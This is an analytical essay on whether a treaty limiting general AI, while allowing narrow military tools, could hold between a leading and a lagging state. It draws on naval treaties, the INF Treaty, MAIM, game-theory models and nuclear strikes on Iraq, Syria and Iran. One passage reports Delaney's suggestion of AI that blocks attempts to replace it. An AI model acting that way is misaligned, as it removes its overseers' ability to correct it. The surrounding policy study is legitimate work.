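Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on either force would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and that Britain was safe only while other countries didn't know this. If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

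During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count without entering each other's territory. Talks about freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar ones succeeded in 1972, after spy satellites had improved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and anywhere, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

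Officials in all three settings described the trade-off in their own words, which is fairly strong evidence that it has blocked agreements, but weaker evidence that removing it would have been enough to produce them. Coe and Vaynman argue that with perfect and harmless inspection, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. But in their model the deal only has to stop a state from arming, whereas a tool-only treaty lets the leader keep building tools.

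### Military AI that looks like civilian AI

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI. They argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, so they need to look closely. But both the armed forces and the economy use AI everywhere, so a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

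Nuclear technology has only the first of these features. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but inspectors who visit it learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or most of its industry. Space technology gained both features during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites for many purposes. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

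Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors verifying limits on advanced AI models would probably need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which no major power would be likely to allow. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But they think the line between military and civilian technology can change. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, both superpowers had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, which happened to make them easy to tell apart from space rockets.

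Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments draw such lines for AI on purpose, through an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies. Members would give their military systems features that civilian ones lack, such as built-in digital markers, special chips, isolated networks and decisions that a person can trace. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to allies that followed the same rules. Companies might join for access to government contracts. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

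However, a missile silo is expensive and hard to hide, while a government that wants a secret military model can leave out the marker. Vaynman and Volpe expect audits and established habits to discourage this, but they accept that the cartel could work only if any secret lead would be short, cheating would bring little advantage, and the first state to build general AI would not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. The cartel would therefore work best where the commitment problem is mildest, and it would offer little to a lagging state that feared a decisive strategic advantage.

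The cartel also isn't designed to limit growth. It would help a lagging state count the leader's military tools, but the leader could keep adding to them.

### Inspecting data centres

A tool-only treaty could avoid some of these problems by limiting computation, as the drafts by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues do. Inspectors would count chips and measure how much computing they did, without having to judge what each model was for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines a more modest version, in which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Large runs need thousands of chips, a lot of power and heavy cooling, so they are easier to find than most software.

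But the same data centre might serve scientists, companies and spies. Daley points out that even limited monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings house secret work. AI makes this worse because a system that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at inferring other things from the same records. An inspected government has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using the tools available five years later.

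Daley's main argument is that these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He sees a precedent in the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it was willing to accept, not on seismology, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

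Daley recommends inspection systems that can confirm compliance while revealing very little else, and that let the inspected side check what the inspectors have collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but it is still conjecture that this would hold up against a determined state. Some proposals go further and build limits into the chips. Daley also wants joint technical tests to begin before governments settle their positions. The scientists who did such joint work on nuclear testing took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

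Computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. As methods improve, a training run below the limit may produce a model the limit was meant to prevent, and developers can add abilities after training by letting a model reason for longer. Inspectors could report full compliance while the leader's permitted tools became much stronger.

Daley assumes that both countries expect development to continue and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. He notes that if a lead could become permanent, the lagging state might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no incentive to join. A tool-only treaty has a similar weakness, because a larger power shift increases the lagging state's need for inspection while making the leader less willing to provide it.

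### Growth that needs no hiding

Even perfect inspection would not solve the main problem of a tool-only treaty. Inspectors would look for general systems, but a leader could spend ten years improving its flaw-finding, targeting and materials tools without breaking any rule.

Debs and Monteiro's result offers some hope, because the lagging state could watch the leader's growth and threaten to leave the treaty if it went too far. If one step were large enough to make that threat believable, the leader would have reason not to take it. But the growth would probably come in many small steps, some of them taken by private companies for commercial reasons, and the treaty would not specify how much growth was too much. A lagging state that left over conduct the treaty allowed would have to justify itself to the other members, and the leader could keep each step just small enough that leaving would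 be hard to justify.

Negotiators could add limits on the tools themselves, but the trade-off between transparency and security would be most severe for such limits. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, since they are not large physical objects and they resemble civilian software. Inspectors would need access to military networks to check these weapons, and the permitted tools would make that access more dangerous over time. An attacker with a better flaw-finding tool might be able to work out exactly where to break in from a network description that looked harmless at signing. The lagging state would suffer most because the leader would have the better tool. It could therefore safely accept less inspection just as it needed more.

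Inspection could also show the lagging state how far behind it is. In the running example, no deal can hold if the leader's chance of winning next period will be above about 72 percent. If the lagging state expects 68 percent and the true figure is 75, accurate inspections give it a reason to leave a treaty it would otherwise have kept. If it fears 78 percent and the true figure is 70, the same inspections save the treaty. A leader might therefore want to keep inspectors away from its permitted tools if it knew that its real strength would alarm its rival. But American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt, and a lagging state could easily interpret the leader's refusal the same way.

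## How and when a lagging state might break the treaty

A lagging state that learned how quickly its rival was pulling ahead could demand new terms, withdraw openly, cheat in secret, sabotage the leader's AI programmes or attack. Each response has drawbacks and prevents some part of the power shift. The best choice depends mainly on how large a shift the state expects.

### What each response costs and prevents

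The lagging state can demand new terms with almost no effort. It might ask for tighter limits on flaw-finding tools, or for access to the leader's materials software. How much this helps depends on the leader, which will concede more if it believes its rival would otherwise leave. But a bluffing state would make the same threat, so the leader may not believe it. The demand also warns the leader that its rival is thinking of leaving. Such demands may often fail, since shifts in power had no clear effect on renegotiation in the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied.

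A lagging state that withdraws openly loses whatever the treaty provided, including protection from a dangerous race. It can then train general systems that might cancel out the leader's better narrow tools, but the leader can then train them too. When Japan left the naval treaties, the United States was also free to build more warships, and Japan ended up further behind. Withdrawal works best for a state that is closer to the leader in general AI than in narrow tools, or that is willing to take risks the leader would not.

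A state that cheats in secret avoids this problem, because the leader keeps obeying the limits. But the secret programme has to stay small enough to hide from inspectors, so it will usually close less of the gap than an open one. If the leader discovers it, the treaty may end before the lagging state is ready to race.

Sabotage slows the leader down instead of speeding up the lagging state. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a victim's response will depend on how destructive and outrageous the attack is and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. A state may therefore have little to lose from covert sabotage. Mueller warns that in such cases it has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail.

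However, the leader can repair the damage from sabotage. Narrow tools are also hard to sabotage, because hundreds of companies and military units could go on using and improving them on ordinary computers, whereas a huge training run needs a few large data centres. Sabotage would therefore probably do more to stop a forbidden general system than to stop the growth the treaty permits.

An open attack could set the leader back the most, because it could destroy factories and power stations as well as data centres. It would also be by far the most damaging option for the attacker, especially against a nuclear power, and the surviving engineers would still know how to build the tools.

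### A worked comparison

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two states divide benefits worth 1 in total, and the leader's tools will shift 0.15 of this from the lagging state to the leader. If the lagging state withdraws, it loses 0.02 and prevents 40 percent of the shift. If it attacks, it loses 0.15 and prevents 90 percent.

If the state withdraws, it loses 0.02 plus the remaining 60 percent of the shift, or 0.11 altogether. If it attacks, it loses 0.165, which is more than the 0.15 it would lose by doing nothing. But if the shift is 0.4, the state loses 0.26 by withdrawing and only 0.19 by attacking. Attacking becomes better than withdrawing once the shift exceeds 0.26.

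The table adds cheating and sabotage, also with invented numbers. It leaves out the demand for new terms because the leader decides what that demand is worth.

| Response | Cost | Share of shift prevented | Total loss, shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.15 | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Cheat | 0.005 | 20% | **0.045** | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.325 |
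| Withdraw | 0.02 | 40% | 0.05 | **0.11** | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Sabotage | 0.06 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.12 | **0.16** | 0.22 |
| Attack | 0.15 | 90% | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.175 | **0.19** |

A lagging state whose outlook slowly worsens will have reason to cheat or withdraw long before it has reason to attack, so most collapses would probably not begin with war. The state would go straight to an attack only if it suddenly learned of a very large shift in power, for example by discovering a tool that the leader had kept secret for years.

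This conclusion is stronger if war is more harmful to the lagging state. If attacking lowers its payoff by 0.5, as it easily could against a nuclear power, attack is not the best choice in the table for a shift of any size. The conclusion is more sensitive to what withdrawal achieves. If the leader gains as much from a free race as the lagging state does, withdrawal prevents nothing. Cheating is then the best response to shifts of up to about 0.14, and sabotage is the best response to shifts from there to 0.3.

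War could still come later, as it did after Japan left the naval treaties. A state that withdraws because of a 0.15 shift in power still faces 0.09 of that shift. If the race that follows raises the expected loss to 0.35, attacking becomes the state's best remaining option.

### When the leader wants to leave

The leader may want to leave the treaty before the lagging state does. At signing, the limits protect the leader from a race it might lose. As its tools improve, it needs that protection less, but the limits still stop it from building general systems.

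Suppose the treaty gives the leader 60 percent of the benefits and a race would destroy 10 percent of them. Leaving becomes worthwhile once the leader's chance of winning the race is above about 67 percent, since 90 percent of 67 percent is about 60 percent. If its chance of winning started at 60 percent, a rise of only about 7 points is enough. If the leader thinks a race would destroy 30 percent of the benefits, it will stay until its chance of winning reaches about 86 percent.

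The lagging state could keep the leader in the treaty by giving it a larger share, which may be what the leader wants when it threatens to leave. But the lagging state can also estimate when the leader will want to leave, and it has reason to act before then. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty went smoothly because Russia could still retaliate afterwards. A lagging state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would be more likely to act during the notice period or earlier.

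### What opens and closes a window

A state has a window of opportunity when it expects to be worse off later and can still act to prevent that. The lagging state may expect the leader to soon have tools that can find its missile launchers, or it may have a temporary advantage, such as knowing about a secret flaw in the leader's networks. The leader may also depend for a time on a few data centres that it hasn't yet learned to protect.

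The leader closes the window by repairing the flaw, spreading out its data centres or finishing the tool. A window can also close harmlessly if the lagging state catches up or finds it can live with the leader's advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive a rival's lead by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI weapons. A state that could survive such a lead would have less to fear from missing a window.

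Governments act on the deadline they believe in, even if they are wrong about it. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast general AI is actually approaching than on what decision-makers believe and expect about its progress. He did not expect general AI before the 2030s, and he assumed that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote in 2025, but his argument does not depend on when general AI arrives.

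A government will demand less evidence before it attacks if it believes that an attack will soon stop working. Take the shift of 0.4 again, and suppose the lagging state thinks there is an even chance that the leader is about to gain that much and an even chance that nothing will change. Attacking now loses the state 0.15 but prevents a loss of 0.36 if the danger is real, for an average gain of 0.03. Waiting a year to find out, and then attacking only if the danger is real, gains it an average of 0.105, provided that the attack would work as well next year. So the state should wait. But if it believes that an attack will be useless in a year, waiting gains it nothing, so it attacks now, even though it thinks there is an even chance that the danger isn't real.

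A government is also unlikely to find out that its deadline was false. If it attacks in March because it thinks its chance will be gone by June, nobody will see whether it would still have had that chance in June. A real deadline will not cause an attack if nobody notices it.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, when states can easily misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and that more speed would make this worse. Kreps's argument is a problem for a tool-only treaty, which would prolong the ambiguous period for as long as it lasted. Inspectors could remove some of the ambiguity about general systems, but most of the ambiguity about the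 permitted tools would remain.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal about AI and preventive action, treats the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which the paper compares to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Because every state expects this, none makes such a bid.

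Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states if the rival lost control of it, or if it kept control and used it against them. They therefore expect other states to act rather than wait. Their proposal depends on sabotage being fairly easy, and it includes measures to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to stay competitive in AI.

Under a tool-only treaty, MAIM could help to enforce the ban on general systems, because a state that prepared a forbidden training run would risk having rivals sabotage it. It would do much less to limit the leader's permitted growth, because a state that improves its materials software by a few percent every month never makes a recognisable bid for dominance. The leader's better tools would also help it to protect its own data centres, so the threat of sabotage would weaken as the lagging state needed it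 more.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and puts a probability on each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, takes the United States as the leader and China as the lagging state:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
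- If so, China acts against American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works as described. The estimate is rough. If each probability were 10 points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were 10 points higher, it would be 39 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China delays the American projects and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That outcome is the most dangerous, and it is not much less likely than the one MAIM's supporters hope for.

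Delaney's second claim relies on Fearon's commitment problem, since no earlier promise would be likely to bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney mentions one possible exception, which is that American developers could build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to replace it with AI that would help. The United States might not want to constrain itself that much.

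A leader with a decisive advantage might still leave its rival alone. Delaney distinguishes being able to win any conflict from being able to win while losing almost nothing. If subduing China would disrupt trade, divert resources from a booming economy or put a few American cities at risk, the United States might decide it wasn't worth the trouble. Under Powell's test, avoiding those losses is part of the surplus that can sustain a deal.

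China might also decide that it does not need to act. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach general AI first and then copy their work, believing it would be better at using the technology. It might even doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Spying on the American companies would help China carry out this plan, but sabotaging them would hinder it.

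A lagging state in a tool-only treaty could follow the same plan by copying the leader's permitted tools. This might not break the treaty, and it would directly reduce the shift in power. But Delaney points out that having the same models is not enough if the leader has many more chips to run them on.

### The case against it

Several RAND researchers reject MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates and adds to their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

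Mazarr does not find the threat credible. He thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. He fears that the two countries would watch each other with growing paranoia and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks that MAIM, which requires each side to be ready to strike first, is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

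Delaney replies to some of these points. Computing power for AI is still concentrated in fairly few places. Vague limits can also deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. And a state could start with mild actions, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

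How easy it is to disrupt AI projects is partly a factual question, and the answer will change as companies build more data centres. Mazarr seems to have the stronger argument about thresholds for narrow tools. NATO can see an aircraft cross a border, but it is much harder to tell when a flaw-finding tool has become too good.

Mazarr himself thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across different fields, so no single moment will let one state dominate. He expects this to reduce the temptation to attack. He also reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. He accepts that leaders might act in destabilising ways if they came to believe that such a moment was coming.

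Gradual AI progress makes a sudden attack over a single breakthrough less likely, but the lagging state still has a reason to leave the treaty. Gradual progress can be fast, as METR's estimates show, and Krainin found that even slow shifts in power can cause a war if they last.

### Burdette and Demelash on the risk of war

In the most direct estimate of the danger, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for preventive action over general AI and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. According to the newsletter Import AI, their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what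 the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash consider the first variable most dangerous when leaders expect general AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if both would come quickly and last. Narrow tools would probably score lower, since a lead in codebreaking would come suddenly but be brief, and a lead in weapons production would last but grow slowly.

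Preventive action would also work less well against narrow tools, since these can run in many places. The harm an attacker would bring on itself depends more on the two states than on the technology. Between nuclear powers, that harm could be enormous after an open attack but small after a covert one that the victim could not trace.

A lagging state is more likely to attack if it believes conflict is inevitable, an effect that the table of responses leaves out. Suppose the state sees an even chance of a war with the leader in the next few years, perhaps over Taiwan, and that this war would cost as much as an attack now. Attacking now then adds only half of its 0.15 cost, because the state already expected to bear the other half on average. An attack becomes better than doing nothing once the shift exceeds 0.083, instead of 0.167. A treaty that reduced general hostility between its members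 might therefore do more to prevent an attack than one with slightly tighter limits on tools.

Burdette and Demelash also found that states were relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to prevent one. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a desperate lagging state would attack. A leader that had left the treaty and built a general system might attack a rival that was about to build its own, because the leader would have better weapons and more to lose by waiting. A leader still inside the treaty might be tempted to do the same if it discovered a secret project, and it could present the attack as enforcement.

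If beliefs drive the risk, informing governments could increase it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who must either explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become or mostly avoid the subject. But a government that did not believe in the power of AI would have little reason to sign a treaty restricting it, and if it learned the truth later, it would have less time to respond sensibly.

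### Games and simulations

RAND researchers have also modelled the US–China race with game theory. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that builds general AI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than a half. Racing is the best choice for both whenever

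(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, each country can expect 60 when neither accelerates. A country that accelerates alone can expect 84 minus *c*, the cost of the danger, so it gains if *c* is below 24. Both countries then race and end up worse off than if neither had, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

If *c* is 30, neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate, so restraint can last. But racing can last too, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by racing and only 6 by holding back. In this case a treaty needs only to convince each side that the other is holding back, and good inspections could do that.

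In a second version, general AI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, the countries benefit from the AI they already have. With *c* at 15 and a 10 percent chance of general AI arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if its payoff per round is at least 1 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 9. A treaty that holds easily while general AI seems distant could therefore fail once both governments think it is near.

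Permitted tools could supply this extra payoff, so in the model they help sustain the treaty. But Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical and suggest unequal payoffs as an extension. If tools gave the leader a payoff of 5 a round and the lagging state 0.5, the lagging state would get too little even when the chance of general AI was only 10 percent. The model also covers how fast the countries race, since neither can choose to ban general AI.

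*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar dilemma but finds that the two countries sabotage each other, even though they would grow fastest by cooperating. In Root's models, decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first each make the situation less stable. Large shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation. Repeated play helps cooperation in one study and harms it in the other, so such results depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. They are better for identifying which beliefs matter than for predicting what China or the United States would do.

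Simulations with people point to some of the same beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. The participants first heard that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach general AI within 12 months, and then that an American company said it had already crossed a threshold for general AI and was asking for government support.

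Participants who thought that general AI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, some of which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. This supports Mueller's point, since participants in the same exercise drew different conclusions from the same scenario.

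The evidence is limited because the players were giving advice in an imaginary crisis and would not have to live with the results. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations, but these six concerned a race without a treaty, in which the Americans feared falling behind. An exercise about a tool-only treaty would need players to act as the lagging state while a rival grows stronger without breaking the rules.

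### Signs that a window is opening

Outsiders would rarely see a government's private forecasts, but they could watch for behaviour that usually follows from them. Every such sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | If a window is opening | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The lagging state demands new terms | It sets a date and names a particular tool that it fears | It repeats an old complaint before a routine review and sets no date |
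| It buys chips and power equipment | It builds large sites that have no obvious customers | Commercial services soon fill the new sites, and inspectors can visit |
| It restricts inspectors | It closes several AI sites at once and offers no other way to check them | It closes one site after a spying scandal and offers another way to check it |
| Officials talk about a deadline | Political leaders, military plans and budgets all start to use the same date | One general uses the date to ask for money, then moves it back a year later |
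| Supporters of the treaty lose their jobs | The government removes them from the armed forces and the foreign ministry together | A newly elected government replaces officials everywhere and keeps the treaty staff |
| Armed forces disperse | They move without notice and stay dispersed, while the state also protects its data centres | They announce an exercise and return on schedule |
| The leader complains about the limits | It prepares sites and staff for general AI and says that the limits help a country outside the treaty | Politicians complain, but they fund only permitted tools |

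History supports some of these signs better than others. Japan's government forced supporters of the naval treaties into retirement shortly before it withdrew, and American officials pointed to countries outside the ABM Treaty before the United States left it. But the United States misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

A single warning sign is not enough to conclude that a state will break the treaty. Suppose the risk of a breach is 3 percent a year, and a certain sign appears before 80 percent of breaches but also in 10 percent of years without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a breach is only about 20 percent. Two such signs would raise it to about 66 percent if they were independent. They often wouldn't be, since one budget dispute could produce both an alarming speech and a large order for chips.

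Overreacting to a false alarm could create a real threat. If the leader saw its rival buying chips and rushed to protect its own data centres, the rival might conclude that this was its last chance to act. The leader would do better to first ask for an explanation and request a visit to the rival's new sites.

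## How often states have attacked to stop a rival's rise

In peacetime, governments have considered attacking a rising rival much more often than they have attacked one. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons programmes, because a bomb can shift power suddenly and an attacker can target the specific facilities needed to build one.

### What the counts show

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It counts a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leader approved a strike that never took place, its government asked another for help with one, or its leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for one in private.

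Attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely if the two states had already fought each other, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

Earlier violence between two states had a large effect on the risk of an attack. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of replication attempts, gives a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers got the same result when they reran the code on the same data. In a logit model, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, this coefficient would multiply the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent range of 2.4 to 124. The absolute risk could still be small. If, for example, the odds in a given year were 1 in 5,000 for two states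 that had never fought, they would be about 1 in 300 for two that had.

Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. For example, the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. These attacks are weak evidence about when states will start a war, because the attackers were already fighting one. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

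Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the theory on wars in general. The theory depends on what leaders expected to happen, which data on past power don't show, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used it to estimate the state's chance of winning a future war against another. When that chance went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory, though leaders may not have expected what the model predicted, and a war can become more likely and still be very unlikely.

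Levy, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, points out that historians find preventive reasoning behind many decisions to fight. This is compatible with the low counts because historians start from wars and look back for motives. Suppose 1,000 shifts in power lead to 10 wars, and 15 other wars have different causes. Preventive motives would then explain 40 percent of the wars, but only 1 percent of the shifts would lead to war.

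### Iraq and Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Success looked likely because the programme depended heavily on one reactor. The raid killed few people (10 Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian), and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, could do little in return.

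France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to give Iraq's nuclear programme any more help. But according to the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Dan Reiter has challenged the common view that the raid succeeded. Iraq then built a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed.

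In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher also describes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have a bomb within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad, or between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own. The White House budget director suggested the war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. American leaders were right that they could defeat Iraq's army quickly, but the nuclear programme they feared did not exist, and the war cost more than $800 billion.

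In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush declined, and wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself that September. It did not publicly admit this for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

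Israel and the United States both expected the strike to work. But the prospect of a Syrian bomb probably worried Israel more, since Syria had fought several wars against Israel and none against the United States. The United States also had more reason to fear the reaction to a strike, because it was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### The Iran nuclear deal and its collapse

In 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran*, Iran had to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 percent for 15 years and its working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds for 10 years. If inspectors suspected a violation at a site, Iran had to let them in within 24 days.

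The agreement took effect in January 2016, so the centrifuge limit would have ended in January 2026 and the stockpile limit in January 2031. Everyone could therefore see a power shift coming. President Barack Obama said in 2015 that after about 13 years, Iran might need almost no time to produce the material for a bomb. He still thought the delay was worthwhile because Iran might reach that point much sooner without a deal.

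President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected to the deal's expiry dates, but also to Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported, so the dates alone cannot explain his decision. The withdrawal also made the danger arrive sooner, as Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, far above the 3.67 percent the deal allowed (The Washington Times, 2026).

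By May 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of this uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on June 13, shortly before the United States and Iran were due to hold more talks, and American bombers joined about a week later. According to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

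Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he wanted to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme, although Israel had no weapon that could reach the most deeply buried sites. Davenport suggests that he hoped the United States would join the attack, and it did. Attacking also looked less dangerous for Israel than before, because it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah the previous year.

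The US Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by "maybe a few months", the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Iran then stopped cooperating with inspectors, and in November 2026 it still had not let them back into the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

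Britain, France and Germany faced a different deadline, because their power under the 2015 deal to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran would expire in October 2025. They restored the sanctions that September.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They called the attack "pre-emptive", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of their main goals was to eliminate Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, which is a preventive aim.

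After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on June 17 that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Expiry dates were again a problem. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump had moved from demanding a permanent ban on enrichment to accepting a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. When a reporter asked how the deal could stop Iran from ever getting a bomb, Trump answered the commitment problem with a threat that Iran would "be bombed" if it broke the deal.

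Fighting resumed before the end of June. The United States launched more strikes in November while Trump claimed progress in the talks, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). By early December, the talks had stalled, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

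*Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) describes two governments that each act as if time is on their side. In the standard model, both sides agree about who is rising. If each instead thinks it will be stronger later, neither has a motive to attack to stop the other's rise, but neither sees much reason to make concessions now.

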